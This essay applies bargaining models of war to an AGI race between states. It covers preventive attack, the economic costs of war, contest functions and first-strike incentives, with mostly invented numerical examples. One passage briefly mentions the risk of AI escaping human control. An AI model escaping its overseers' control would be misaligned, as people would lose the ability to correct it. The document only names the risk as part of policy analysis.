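*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines when leaders would find these risks worth taking. It considers four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well different preventive actions would work, what a state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands without fighting, which is the kind of peace that the declining state fears in Fearon's theory.

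These variables imply that the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that change will be rapid, and that the first state to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage. Clark (2025), discussing the study in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, explains why speed matters. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that has fallen behind may feel it still has time to catch up. It would have less time if AI systems began to improve themselves and quickly changed the military balance.

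Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge war unlikely in absolute terms. They think it is more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general.

Stability depends on what leaders expect of AGI, as Mueller argues, so a government that wrongly dismissed a real threat would hold off on a preventive attack. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks economies, armed forces and governments will then need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

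Some governments may well see little reason to attack a rival that is close to AGI. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then be counterproductive, because China would want to spy on them. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI system built by a private company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Dismissing it may make preventive war less likely, but may also lead them to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control.

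Warning governments about advanced AI could therefore make them more willing to attack, a dilemma Clark finds in the RAND study. *Against racing to AGI* observes that losing the race is much less frightening if AI gives the winner no decisive strategic advantage. Mueller advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate the military power AGI would bring if its rival is already anxious about that power. He admits that the American government has little influence here compared with AI companies, which have strong reasons to make large claims when seeking investment.

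Even leaders who expect the worst would have to believe that an attack would work without leading to a ruinous war. Burdette and Demelash, quoted by Clark, write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought force could save them from a hostile rival's lasting dominance while avoiding a general war. A state that is behind would find both parts of that belief hard to justify, because an attack would cause only a short delay and risk retaliation.

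A state that already has AGI may find the belief easier to hold, which could be one reason why Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely. Its cyberweapons and defences might be good enough to reduce the harm from retaliation. It could also use the delay to extend its lead. Three years might be enough for it to get so far ahead that no rival could ever catch up, but would help little if the attacker were still as far behind at the end as it was at the start.

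## How much would an automated economy lose by fighting?

Preventive strikes tempt governments because they destroy little. The losses from a full-scale war between post-AGI states might also come to look small if machines could replace within a few years whatever it destroyed. The destruction share, d, measures a war's losses over the whole future, so it depends on both how severe the damage is and how long it lasts.

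### Two years or twenty

Suppose the stake yields 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.95, so that the whole stake is worth 20. A war that halves the yield for n years then destroys this share of it:

0.5 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The table works this out for several lengths of recovery, all invented, and adds the tolerable shift from Powell's formula, d/(1 − d).

| How long output stays halved | Share of the stake destroyed (d) | Tolerable shift |
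|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 years | 11% | 0.13 |
| 10 years | 20% | 0.25 |
| 20 years | 32% | 0.47 |
| Forever | 50% | Any |

All five cases would look the same a year after the war. But if recovery takes twenty years, the declining state will tolerate a rise of almost a half in its rival's chance of winning, while if recovery takes two years, a rise of a twentieth is enough to make the declining state attack.

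(Powell's simple formula assumes very patient states. If the odds start even, the version with discounting raises the limit for a two-year recovery to 0.08, and for a twenty-year recovery no possible rise leads to war.)

Fast rebuilding can make preventive war more tempting, so estimates of a war's first-year damage are a poor guide to whether that damage will deter anyone.

### Why economies have been slow to rebuild

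In *The Economic Consequences of War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) examined 135 conflicts from the past 75 years. Compared with countries at peace, output was about 3 per cent lower when a conflict began and 16 per cent lower a decade later. This is the opposite of what theory predicts, even without AGI. When a war destroys factories, new ones become more valuable, so investment should rise and the economy should recover quickly.

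They think credit is the main reason. Firms borrow against their buildings and equipment. When war destroys these, banks lend less and firms can't pay to rebuild. Domestic credit fell by 20 per cent in real terms, but interest rates on loans did not fall, which suggests that firms still wanted to borrow and banks would not lend.

Most of these conflicts were civil wars, which do more lasting harm than wars between states. In wars between states, output fell by an average of 10 per cent over the decade, and investment hardly fell at all. At a discount factor of 0.95, a 10 per cent loss would destroy 4 per cent of the stake if it ended after ten years and 10 per cent if it never ended. Peace would then be safe only against power shifts of up to about 0.04 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. A war between great powers could be far worse than the average.

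A post-AGI government might not have to wait for banks, because it could order its machines to rebuild. If machines can make more machines, the speed of recovery depends on how fast they multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's stock of machines doubles every year and a war destroys three quarters of it. The country is then back where it was two years earlier. If growth will eventually level off, for example when the country runs out of energy or land, the war delays the country's whole future by two years. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the country loses at most 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent, of the stake. If the machines took ten years to double, the same destruction would set the country back twenty years, and it could lose up to 64 per cent.

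This depends on growth having a ceiling. If growth never levelled off, a country that lost three quarters of its machines would, in every later year, have a quarter of what it would have had without the war. The war would have destroyed 75 per cent of the stake, however fast the machines multiplied.

How much an automated economy loses also depends on which factories survive. Machines can't build more machines if the enemy has destroyed the factories that make their scarcest parts, and an enemy that wants to do lasting damage will target those.

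### What machines cannot replace

Machines can do the work of people killed in a war, but a government may still count the deaths as a loss. If it values that loss at 10 per cent of the stake, its total loss from a war that halves output for two years rises from 5 to 15 per cent, and the tolerable shift in power rises from 0.05 to 0.17. A government that valued its citizens mainly for their work would have little reason to count their deaths as an additional loss once machines did that work.

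Wars also damage institutions. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) followed 60 economies since 1870 and found persistent declines in media freedom, judicial independence and the fairness of elections in the countries where the fighting took place. Faster construction would not obviously help with any of these.

The largest losses could come from a war that did little visible damage but stopped later growth. Suppose an economy would produce 1 unit a year for ten years and 10 units a year from then on. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, this future output is worth about 128 units. A war that halved output for the first two years would destroy less than 1 per cent of that value. A war that left every building standing but kept output at 1 unit a year forever would destroy 84 per cent. If the expected growth depended on reaching space, a war might do this by filling the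 space around the Earth with debris that nobody could clear.

### When the future outweighs the Earth

The more patient a government is, the less weight it gives to a temporary loss. Halving output for twenty years destroys 32 per cent of the stake at an annual discount factor of 0.95, but 9 per cent at 0.99 and only 1 per cent at 0.999. This is a problem for a restraint agreement meant to leave time for thinking about the long-term future, because the governments most interested in such an agreement may also give temporary ruin the least weight.

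The prospect of very large resources beyond the Earth has a similar effect. Suppose the states expect to divide those resources, and everything on Earth makes up 1 per cent of the total (an invented figure). If a war ruined the Earth forever but the winner could still collect the rest, it would destroy only 1 per cent of what the states could divide, and peace could survive a power shift of at most 0.01.

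For a long time, though, collecting resources in space would depend on Earth. As long as all the factories, launch sites and people are here, a war that ruined the planet would probably also destroy the winner's prospects in space. War would cause a relatively small loss only once industry in space could keep running without Earth.

The calculation also assumes that a government values a thousand times the resources a thousand times as much, though few people value money that way. If a government gave life on Earth 90 per cent of the weight and everything beyond it 10 per cent, the same war would destroy 90 per cent of what it cared about, and no shift in power would make it attack. Bargaining would also be easier, because a state that is nearly as content with a tenth of an enormous total as with half of it loses little when a stronger rival takes most of the rest.

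Some leaders may value survival above any gain, so the size of the stake wouldn't matter to them. They would compare their chance of surviving a war now with their chance of surviving under a stronger rival later. They would never fight for distant resources, but they might attack if they thought the rival would eventually destroy them.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Fighting would interrupt trade, and many people expect this to prevent war. Lost trade adds to the destruction share, but only while the interruption lasts and only if the trade would have continued in peacetime. Suppose trade with a rival provides 10 per cent of a state's yearly output. The state would lose 2.3 per cent of the stake if war stopped that trade for five years, and 10 per cent if war stopped it for good. It would lose only half a per cent if it expected the rival to end the trade after a year anyway.

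Dale Copeland's 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War* is about expectations like these. Liberal theorists hold that trade makes states more peaceful, and realists that dependence makes them insecure. According to the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book, Copeland thinks both can be right, because the effect depends on what a state expects from future trade and investment. A state that expects good business has a lot to lose by fighting, while one that expects its partners to cut it off has less to lose and more to fear from waiting.

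Monteiro and Debs find Copeland's theory useful but incomplete. Citing Snyder's 2015 review, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, they object that Copeland does not trace states' trade expectations to objective features of the international system, which makes his theory hard to apply. They also mention an older problem with the argument that trade promotes peace. If a state becomes cautious because it has a lot of trade to lose, its rival may notice and push harder.

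### Dependence as a reason for war

Their own theory concerns a weaker state that needs something a stronger one controls, such as oil, credit or access to markets. Once the weaker state has invested and produced, the stronger one can use tariffs or sanctions to take part of the proceeds. The weaker state foresees this and invests less, which economists call a hold-up problem. The stronger state would gain if it could commit to restraint, because there would be more for both to share, but it can't.

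Suppose, as an invented example that fits the model, that a state's output is twice the square root of what it invests. If it could keep everything, it would invest 1 and produce 2, for a net gain of 1. If it has a 0.4 chance of winning a war, it can expect to keep only 40 per cent of what it produces. It then invests 0.16 and produces 0.8, and the two states together gain 0.64. They therefore lose 0.36 of the possible gain in every year of peace. If the state's chance of winning were 0.8, the yearly loss would be only 0.04.

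War ends the waste because the winner can invest without fear of being robbed. In the two-period version of the model, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a chance of 0.4 for the weaker state, the states fight if their combined costs of war are below about 18 per cent of the best possible yearly gain. If the weaker state's chance is 0.8, the limit falls to 2 per cent. These figures are calculated from the model, not taken from the paper.

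This means a weak state may attack even while it is rising. It will get better terms by waiting, but the waste in the meantime can be too large to accept. In Fearon's and Powell's models, by contrast, a rising state always waits because its bargaining position is improving.

Monteiro and Debs apply this to Japan in 1941, which fits Powell's formula badly. Japan's economy had grown from 15 per cent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940. In July 1941 the United States stopped selling it oil. The United States could offer better terms in return for Japanese restraint, but nothing would have made it honour them while Japan remained the weaker power.

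Copeland and other scholars also explain the attack by Japan's dependence on American oil. Monteiro and Debs add a reason why a weak country would fight over oil despite such poor odds. It is hard to tell from this case which theory is better, because Japan's leaders both expected to be cut off and actually were. Monteiro and Debs claim only that economic motives were one important cause among several.

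On one account, trade deters war only when neither side can use it as a weapon. Strong trade institutions would make war less likely by making it costly for a powerful state to single out one partner. A weaker state with a large economic sphere of its own would also be harder to coerce.

### A war over Taiwan

The chip industry combines both effects, because a war over Taiwan would interrupt trade that almost every economy needs. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a war there between the United States and China would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of world output. That is more than the pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis cost.

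Bloomberg's estimate covers lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets, though for each industry it counts only the larger of the chip and trade losses. Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that run phones and data centres. Bloomberg assumes that production stops without these chips, and that a factory with half its usual supply makes half its usual goods. In the war scenario, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 per cent. Bloomberg also assumes that Taiwan's own economy shrinks by 40 per cent, based on losses in other modern wars.

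By June 2026, Bloomberg estimated that a war over Taiwan would cut world output by just over 8 per cent (TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026)). Raymond Greene, who heads the American mission in Taipei, said in September that the economic cost of a conflict in the Taiwan Strait could exceed that of the Second World War (Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026)).

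These sums are enormous, but at a discount factor of 0.95, one year's output is only 5 per cent of the value of all future output. The table converts Bloomberg's February estimates for the two main powers into shares of that value, for losses of different durations.

| | Fall in the first year | Loss if it lasts 1 year | Loss if it lasts 5 years | Loss if it is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 11% |
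| United States | 6.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6.6% |

If everything returned to normal after a year, China would lose about half a per cent of its future output. If its leaders believed that all of that output was at stake, as they might in a contest over AGI, the loss would barely deter them. It would deter them much more in a dispute over Taiwan alone. If they thought control of the island was worth 5 per cent of China's future output, the first year's loss would equal 11 per cent of what they hoped to win.

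Bloomberg's estimate is more likely to be too low than too high for a war of this kind. It assumes that neither side attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. It leaves out the minerals and magnets that the United States buys from China, and Bloomberg warns that a collapse in AI investment could add to the American loss. On the other hand, the estimate assumes the war lasts a year, although Bloomberg considers a few months plausible, and stockpiles of chips could reduce the loss.

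China would also be fighting across its own supply route. About $1.3 trillion of its trade, including a third of its imports, passes through the Taiwan Strait, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies report described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Moving goods from Guangzhou to Tianjin can cost about three times as much by land as by sea.

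The cost of losing Taiwan's chips will fall as other countries build their own chip factories. Bloomberg estimates that a cut-off would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026 and about 1 million in 2030. Governments build these factories to protect themselves, but the factories also make a war over Taiwan less expensive.

### Would AGI let states do without each other?

So far AI has increased trade. Ludovic Subran, the chief economist of Allianz, said in October 2026 that world trade was growing by 1 per cent that year but shrinking by 4 per cent without AI goods and services (Khaleej Times, *Regional conflict costs GCC one percentage point of GDP a month*, 2026). He linked this to spending on data centres, which could slow once countries have built what they need.

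AGI might reverse the trend towards specialisation between countries. Countries specialise partly because their workers have different skills and earn different wages. A country without chip engineers could run as many AGI engineers as its computers allowed, and low wages would matter less where machines did the work. But minerals and energy would still be unevenly distributed, and a country that couldn't make advanced chips would need to get some from elsewhere before AGI engineers could teach it how.

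Governments are also trying to become more self-sufficient through policy. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute argues that Beijing has been reducing its dependence on the West and preparing its people for hardship, so Washington should not expect economic losses to deter Beijing (World Journal's *為何美國非保台不可？*).

Self-sufficient states would lose no trade by fighting, but they would also be free of the leverage that makes dependent states insecure. Monteiro and Debs point out that the American and Soviet blocs traded little with each other during the Cold War, so neither could hold back the other's growth. If trade would recover within a few years of a war, losing it adds little to the destruction share, and removing the leverage may help peace more than removing the cost of lost trade hurts it.

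The years before self-sufficiency look more dangerous. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether computing power will become a decisive resource for national power. If it does, a state that can cut off its rival's chips can slow the rival's whole economy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2018, Monteiro and Debs expected economic relations between the two countries to keep promoting peace as long as China belonged to the World Trade Organization and the United States would lose a lot by restricting China's access to markets. But a government may accept such losses to restrict one product if it thinks that product will decide the balance of power.

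The restrictions also give the rival a reason to build its own chips, and once it can, the state that controls the supply loses its leverage. The rival's progress towards self-sufficiency is therefore itself a power shift, which the supplying state can foresee and may want to prevent.

### Who bears the loss?

The analysis so far treats each state as a single actor that bears all its own losses, but in practice some people decide on a war and others suffer from it. Immanuel Kant complained in 1795 that a ruler may go to war "as on a pleasure party for the most trivial reasons" because his banquets and hunts continue regardless.

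Davis's *War as a Redistributive Problem* shows that favoring the people who gain from war does not by itself give a government a reason to fight. Suppose arms makers gain from a war and soldiers lose, and the government cares much more about the arms makers. Since war destroys wealth, the government could still do better by keeping the peace and paying the arms makers out of the wealth this saves. This holds however biased the government is, as long as making the payments adds no cost of its own.

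Such payments are usually costly because taxes discourage work, officials have to collect them, and voters may object to paying off arms makers. In Davis's model, these costs can lead a government to prefer war even without a commitment problem, and they make war more likely when there is one. Suppose the government gives those who gain from war three times the weight of everyone else, and a fifth of whatever it transfers to them is lost, while transfers in the other direction are free. The model then implies that peace has to be worth at least 18 per cent more to the country than war, allowing for the risks, before the government chooses it. If transfers away from those who gain from war were costly too, the government would be less inclined to fight, because it could share less of their gains with everyone else.

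Some countries also lose less because the fighting happens elsewhere. Output falls by almost 10 per cent in a country where the fighting takes place, but Federle and colleagues found no fall in countries that fought only on foreign soil, probably because military spending offset their losses. Their people may still have been worse off, since a country that produces more tanks and fewer houses can have the same output. Countries that stay out of a war can lose a larger share of their output than those that fight it. In Bloomberg's scenario, South Korea loses 23 per cent in the first year, twice as much as China.

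Sending machines to fight reduces the losses from a war because fewer soldiers die, whereas sheltering the rulers only changes who bears those losses. A sheltered government can still start wars that ruin its country, and it would do so more readily if it didn't need its citizens for labour, taxes or soldiers. A post-AGI state might not need them, and they would then have fewer ways to make their rulers take their losses into account.

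Shelters matter most when the rising state has them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and that a war would destroy 30 per cent of what each government values. B can get 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 by fighting now. After the shift, A can insist on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which leaves B with 0.51, so B waits. If shelters cut the loss to A's rulers to 5 per cent, A can insist on 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, which leaves B with only 0.335, so B attacks now. If only B's rulers had such shelters, B could get 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 by fighting now, which is less than 0.51, so B would still wait.

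These figures extend Powell's model in the same way as the earlier example of missile defences. Like those defences, the shelters weaken the threat that protects B after the shift. B could try to restore that threat by targeting things A's rulers do care about, such as the shelters or the data centres they govern through.

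## How much does a lead in AI change the odds of winning?

Powell compares the losses from a war with the size of the power shift, which no government can observe directly. A government can see that a rival has more data centres, better models or more drones, but it has to guess how much these would raise the rival's chance of winning.

New technology usually changes both how destructive war is and how much a lead in capability affects the odds of winning. Drones that could capture a city without wrecking it would make war less destructive and make a lead in drones matter more, and both effects would make peace harder to keep. Stronger fortifications reduce the damage a war does, which gives states less reason to keep the peace, but they also help peace by making it harder for the stronger side to use its strength. Comparing the two effects requires a rule that converts a lead in capability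 into a chance of winning.

### The contest function

Economists call such a rule a contest function. In the version that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes from Gordon Tullock, a state with r times its rival's military capability wins with probability

r^m / (r^m + 1).

The exponent m measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a given lead raises the chance of winning. Equal states each win half the time, whatever m is. A state with twice its rival's capability wins 59 per cent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 89 per cent if m is 3. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls decisiveness crucial in determining how a conflict turns out.

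Suppose that A and B start equal and A then pulls ahead. Under Powell's condition for patient states, peace can survive until A's chance of winning reaches 0.5 + d/(1 − d). If war would destroy 5 per cent of the stake, that is 0.553, or odds of about 1.24 to 1. With m = 1, A has those odds when it has 1.24 times B's capability, a lead of 24 per cent. With m = 3, it needs only the cube root of 1.24, a lead of 7 per cent. In general, the largest tolerable ratio is

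r = [(1 + d) / (1 − 3d)]^(1/m).

The table gives the largest lead that peace can survive. The figures come from combining the two models, and neither author states them. A lead of 200 per cent means having three times the rival's capability.

| Share of the stake a war would destroy (d) | Tolerable lead if m = 0.5 | If m = 1 | If m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 53% | 24% | 7% |
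| 10% | 147% | 57% | 16% |
| 20% | 800% | 200% | 44% |
| 33% or more | Any | Any | Any |

When the share destroyed by war, d, is small, the tolerable lead is roughly 4d/m, where m is decisiveness. Tripling decisiveness therefore shrinks the tolerable lead about as much as cutting destruction to a third. Fortifications that halved d from 10 to 5 per cent but lowered m from 3 to 1 would still make peace safer, because the tolerable lead would rise from 16 to 24 per cent.

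These leads are upper limits, because they apply only if B keeps the whole peace surplus after the shift. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake, sharing the surplus equally would reduce the tolerable lead from 200 to 67 per cent with m = 1, and from 44 to 19 per cent with m = 3.

The extreme case is Frederick Lanchester's equations for combat, in which the larger force always wins. Hirshleifer points out that the contest function approaches this result as m grows without limit. The slightest lead then takes A from an even chance to certain victory, and B would attack unless war would destroy at least a third of the stake.

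Extra capability changes the odds most when the two sides are close. With m = 1, a state that doubles its capability raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.67 if it starts level with its rival, but only from 0.90 to 0.95 if it already has nine times its rival's capability.

### When both sides grow

In this formula only the ratio matters, so the odds stay the same if both states become ten times stronger. Hirshleifer also describes a rival formula in which the odds depend on the absolute gap between the two sides. If their capabilities are C₁ and C₂, the first wins with probability

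1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))),

where k plays the same part as m. He thinks the ratio suits an idealised war, fought on uniform ground with full information. The gap suits a war in which the loser has places of refuge, information is poor and the winner tires. In such a war, a state that puts up no resistance may still keep something, because the victor has to find and extract the spoils.

The choice of formula matters when economies grow quickly. Suppose, in an invented example, that A has 110 units of capability, B has 100, and k is 0.04. A wins with probability 0.60. If both then grow tenfold at the same rate and k doesn't change, the gap widens from 10 units to 100 and A's chance rises to 0.98. War would have to destroy at least 28 per cent of the stake to keep B from attacking before the shift. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, A's chance would stay at 0.52.

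Theory doesn't settle which formula to use. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show four separate ways to derive the ratio formula, which makes it less arbitrary than it looks, but none gives a value of m for a war fought with AGI. Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, where extra strength brought increasing returns until the two sides were about equal. That fits the gap formula better than the ratio formula with m = 3, in which increasing returns stop when the weaker side has 79 per cent of its rival's capability.

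### From better AI to better forces

The contest function compares military capability, so a lead in AI must first be converted into a lead in military capability. Suppose that a state with r times as much AI as its rival has r^a times as much military capability. The decisiveness of a lead in AI is then a × m, where m is the decisiveness of a lead in military capability. If a is 0.5, a state needs four times as much AI as its rival to have twice as much military capability. With m = 3 and a war that would destroy 5 per cent of the stake, peace could then survive a lead of 15 per cent in AI, compared with 7 per cent in military capability. This calculation extends the model and uses an invented value for a.

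Faster military research would raise a. If AI made research ten times as fast, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of progress at today's pace. Pruet and colleagues report sharp disagreement about whether this will happen. The head of Microsoft wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by helping researchers get good predictions from wrong theories, and so keep those theories longer. Few people have measured how much the newest models affect research, though Pruet and colleagues think the case for a large effect is getting stronger.

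They also distinguish between gradual and abrupt gains. If AI gets steadily better as a state spends more on it, a rival that is slightly behind in AI is only slightly behind in war, and has little reason to attack. If a little extra computing power can take a state across a threshold that gives it a large military advantage, its rival has much more reason to attack. Military planning may have such thresholds. Suppose a trap looks like a good opportunity for the first seven moves and becomes a disaster on the eighth. A state whose AI can reliably plan eight moves ahead can use this trap against a state whose AI can plan only seven. The same trap fails against a state whose AI can plan eight moves ahead, even if its opponent's AI can plan nine. So *a* may be very large near a threshold and close to zero elsewhere.

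Armed forces also need time to turn ideas into equipment, training and doctrine. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. If both sides take equally long, the delay only postpones the lead. But a two-year lead in research gives no military lead to a state that takes two years longer than its rival to field what it invents. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking a related delay, the time between a government's decision to use its country's computing power for national purposes and that capacity being up and running.

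Even a large lead in forces is less decisive when the outcome of a war also depends on resolve. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects states to remain able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after AGI, which would make wars between nuclear powers depend partly on resolve. If half of all wars between A and B became contests of resolve that either could win with equal probability, A's overall chance of winning could never exceed 0.75, however large its lead. War would then need to destroy only 20 per cent of the stake, rather than 33 per cent, to rule out preventive war. If war would destroy 5 per cent, the tolerable lead with m = 1 would rise from 24 to 53 per cent.

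Defences that favour whoever already holds the ground have a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs three times the defender's capability for an even chance of success, and that m is 3. An attacker that started level with the defender and then doubled its capability would raise its chance of success from 4 to 23 per cent. Without the defender's advantage, the same doubling would raise it from 50 to 89 per cent.

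### Offence, defence and the number of weapons

The balance of offence and defence is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that it depends on how much both sides invest as well as on the weapons of the era, although analysts often treat it as fixed by the weapons alone. They find that in several kinds of conflict, when both sides increase their investment equally, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

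Their model of a ground invasion has a border with ten places to attack. Each place has room for one unit of force, and an attacker must have more than twice the defender's strength at a place to break through there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, the attacker puts all of it in one place, where the defender has only a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. If each side has two units, 1.2 get through. With four units each, the figure is back to 0.8, and with five it is zero. (These results are calculated from their formula.)

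Once the defender has five units, the attacker can't break through even with ten or a hundred, because it has no room to concentrate them. The model has only one round of fighting, however, so it can't represent a stronger attacker that sends one wave after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not change the basic pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth.

They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws that only an attacker knows about. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and each side finds flaws at random in proportion to its effort. If each side finds two, the defender will on average have missed 1.6 of the attacker's. If each finds five, the defender will have missed 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it will have missed none. Better tools for finding flaws could therefore help attackers for some years and then help defenders, provided defenders find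 flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Defenders would benefit sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

Missile defence is different because interceptors can miss. If each missile is met by one interceptor with a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, on average one missile gets through when ten are fired, and a hundred get through when a thousand are fired. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides build more, unless the defender can deploy so many interceptors that nothing gets past, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt. Drones may eventually make this possible, because they can hover, coordinate and fight several opponents in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe are discussing attacks on a warship, but the same arithmetic would help a weaker nuclear state keep its power to retaliate by building more missiles, even if its rival matched each one with an interceptor.

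AGI could multiply weapons and software attacks very quickly, so post-AGI states might pass through the period that favours attackers in a few years. Garfinkel and Dafoe draw no conclusion about whether this makes war more likely, because scholars disagree about how the balance between attack and defence affects the risk of war.

One reason for the disagreement is that weapons that favour the attacker can also shorten wars. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because they can then deter attacks with little spending. A strong advantage for offence makes war likely, but the wars are smaller, quicker and less destructive. States do worst when neither offence nor defence has a strong advantage, because they must spend heavily on deterrence and any war they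 fight is large. Weapons that favour the attacker therefore tend to raise m and lower d together, the combination that most reduces the lead peace can survive. But the resulting wars may do less harm than the wars and arms races that occur when offence and defence are more evenly matched.

### Would the first superintelligence be decisive?

Some writers expect that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all cognitive work) would gain an advantage no rival could resist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He also thinks the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, also quoted in the survey, think such a state might overwhelm others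 as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. But the Aztecs had no means of destroying Spanish cities, so the comparison holds only if superintelligence could also overcome nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute.

Under the contest function, a state needs 99 times its rival's capability to win with probability 0.99 if m is 1, and 4.6 times if m is 3. A small lead is far below either ratio unless it grows.

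*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a short lead might become a large gap in capability. The first group to automate AI research could use its AI to build better AI, which would speed up the research again, and improvements in chips and algorithms could take this process very far. Suppose B follows the same path as A, six months behind. If capability doubles every year, A has 1.4 times as much as B and, with m = 1, a 0.59 chance of winning. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives A 64 times as much and a 0.98 chance.

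These invented numbers describe growth in military capability, not in AI alone, and factories and armies are unlikely to double every month. The lead would also disappear within six months if A's growth levelled off and B kept following. A would have to use its advantage before then. IAPS suggests that A could interfere with B's AI development while building up its own economy, industry and armed forces.

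Even a very large lead might not be decisive against a nuclear power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically powerful states' ability to impose their preferences on weaker ones. Pimpale, however, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine that deterrence.

The two sides disagree mostly about nuclear forces, not about how fast AI will improve. If the rival's ability to retaliate stays secure, it can destroy A's cities even at a ratio of 64. Otherwise, A is almost certain to win, and with few losses. A decisive advantage seems to require both explosive growth and the defeat of retaliation, so it is less likely than either alone, although explosive growth would make retaliation easier to defeat.

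B may want to attack even if it thinks A is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose A and B are equal, and B believes there is a chance q that A will soon be certain to win any war, and that otherwise nothing will change. B's chance of winning would then fall by an average of 0.5q. If war would destroy 10 per cent of the stake whether it was fought now or later, B attacks when q is above 22 per cent. If A's advantage would also let it fight without any losses, the threshold falls to 18 per cent. These figures extend Powell's model to a government that cares only about average outcomes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares such a decision with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war, and suggests that a government would be most likely to take the risk if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively.

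### The advantage of striking first

AI could also change what a state gains by attacking before its rival does, for example by helping it to find missile launchers while they are still in their garages. Suppose A wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if B attacks. Powell shows that A will then accept a share of the stake only if it is at least (p + f)(1 − d), and B only if its own share is at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Together they want (1 + 2f)(1 − d). No division is safe from attack if this is more than 1, which happens when

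2f(1 − d) > d.

Here 2f replaces the power shift, because a state that chooses to bargain lets its rival strike first. The value of p drops out, so the danger is the same whether or not the two states are equal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B are evenly matched and that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. If war would destroy 10 per cent of the stake, each side can expect 0.54 of it from attacking first, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. If war would destroy 20 per cent, each can expect only 0.48, and an equal division would satisfy both.

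An advantage in striking first also reduces the power shift that peace can survive. If f stays the same throughout, combining Powell's two conditions gives a tolerable shift of

d/(1 − d) − 2f.

With d at 20 per cent and f at 0.05, the tolerable shift falls from 0.25 to 0.15. For equal states with m = 1, that cuts the tolerable lead from 200 per cent to 86 per cent. If defenders have the better odds, f is negative and peace can survive a larger lead.

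Writers on AI sometimes treat the two dangers as one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading power might strike first if it expected others to develop effective missile defences. That motive is preventive, and the leading power could have it even if striking first did not improve its odds of winning.

Fearon distinguishes between attacking first improving a side's odds of winning and it only reducing that side's losses, which people also call an offensive advantage. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning whoever attacks, but the attacker loses only 0.02 of the stake's value in the fighting while the defender loses 0.1. Each side will accept 0.48 or more of the stake, which leaves 0.04 to divide between them. Reducing the attacker's losses alone narrows the range of divisions that neither side would attack to change, but doesn't eliminate it as long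 as the attacker loses something.

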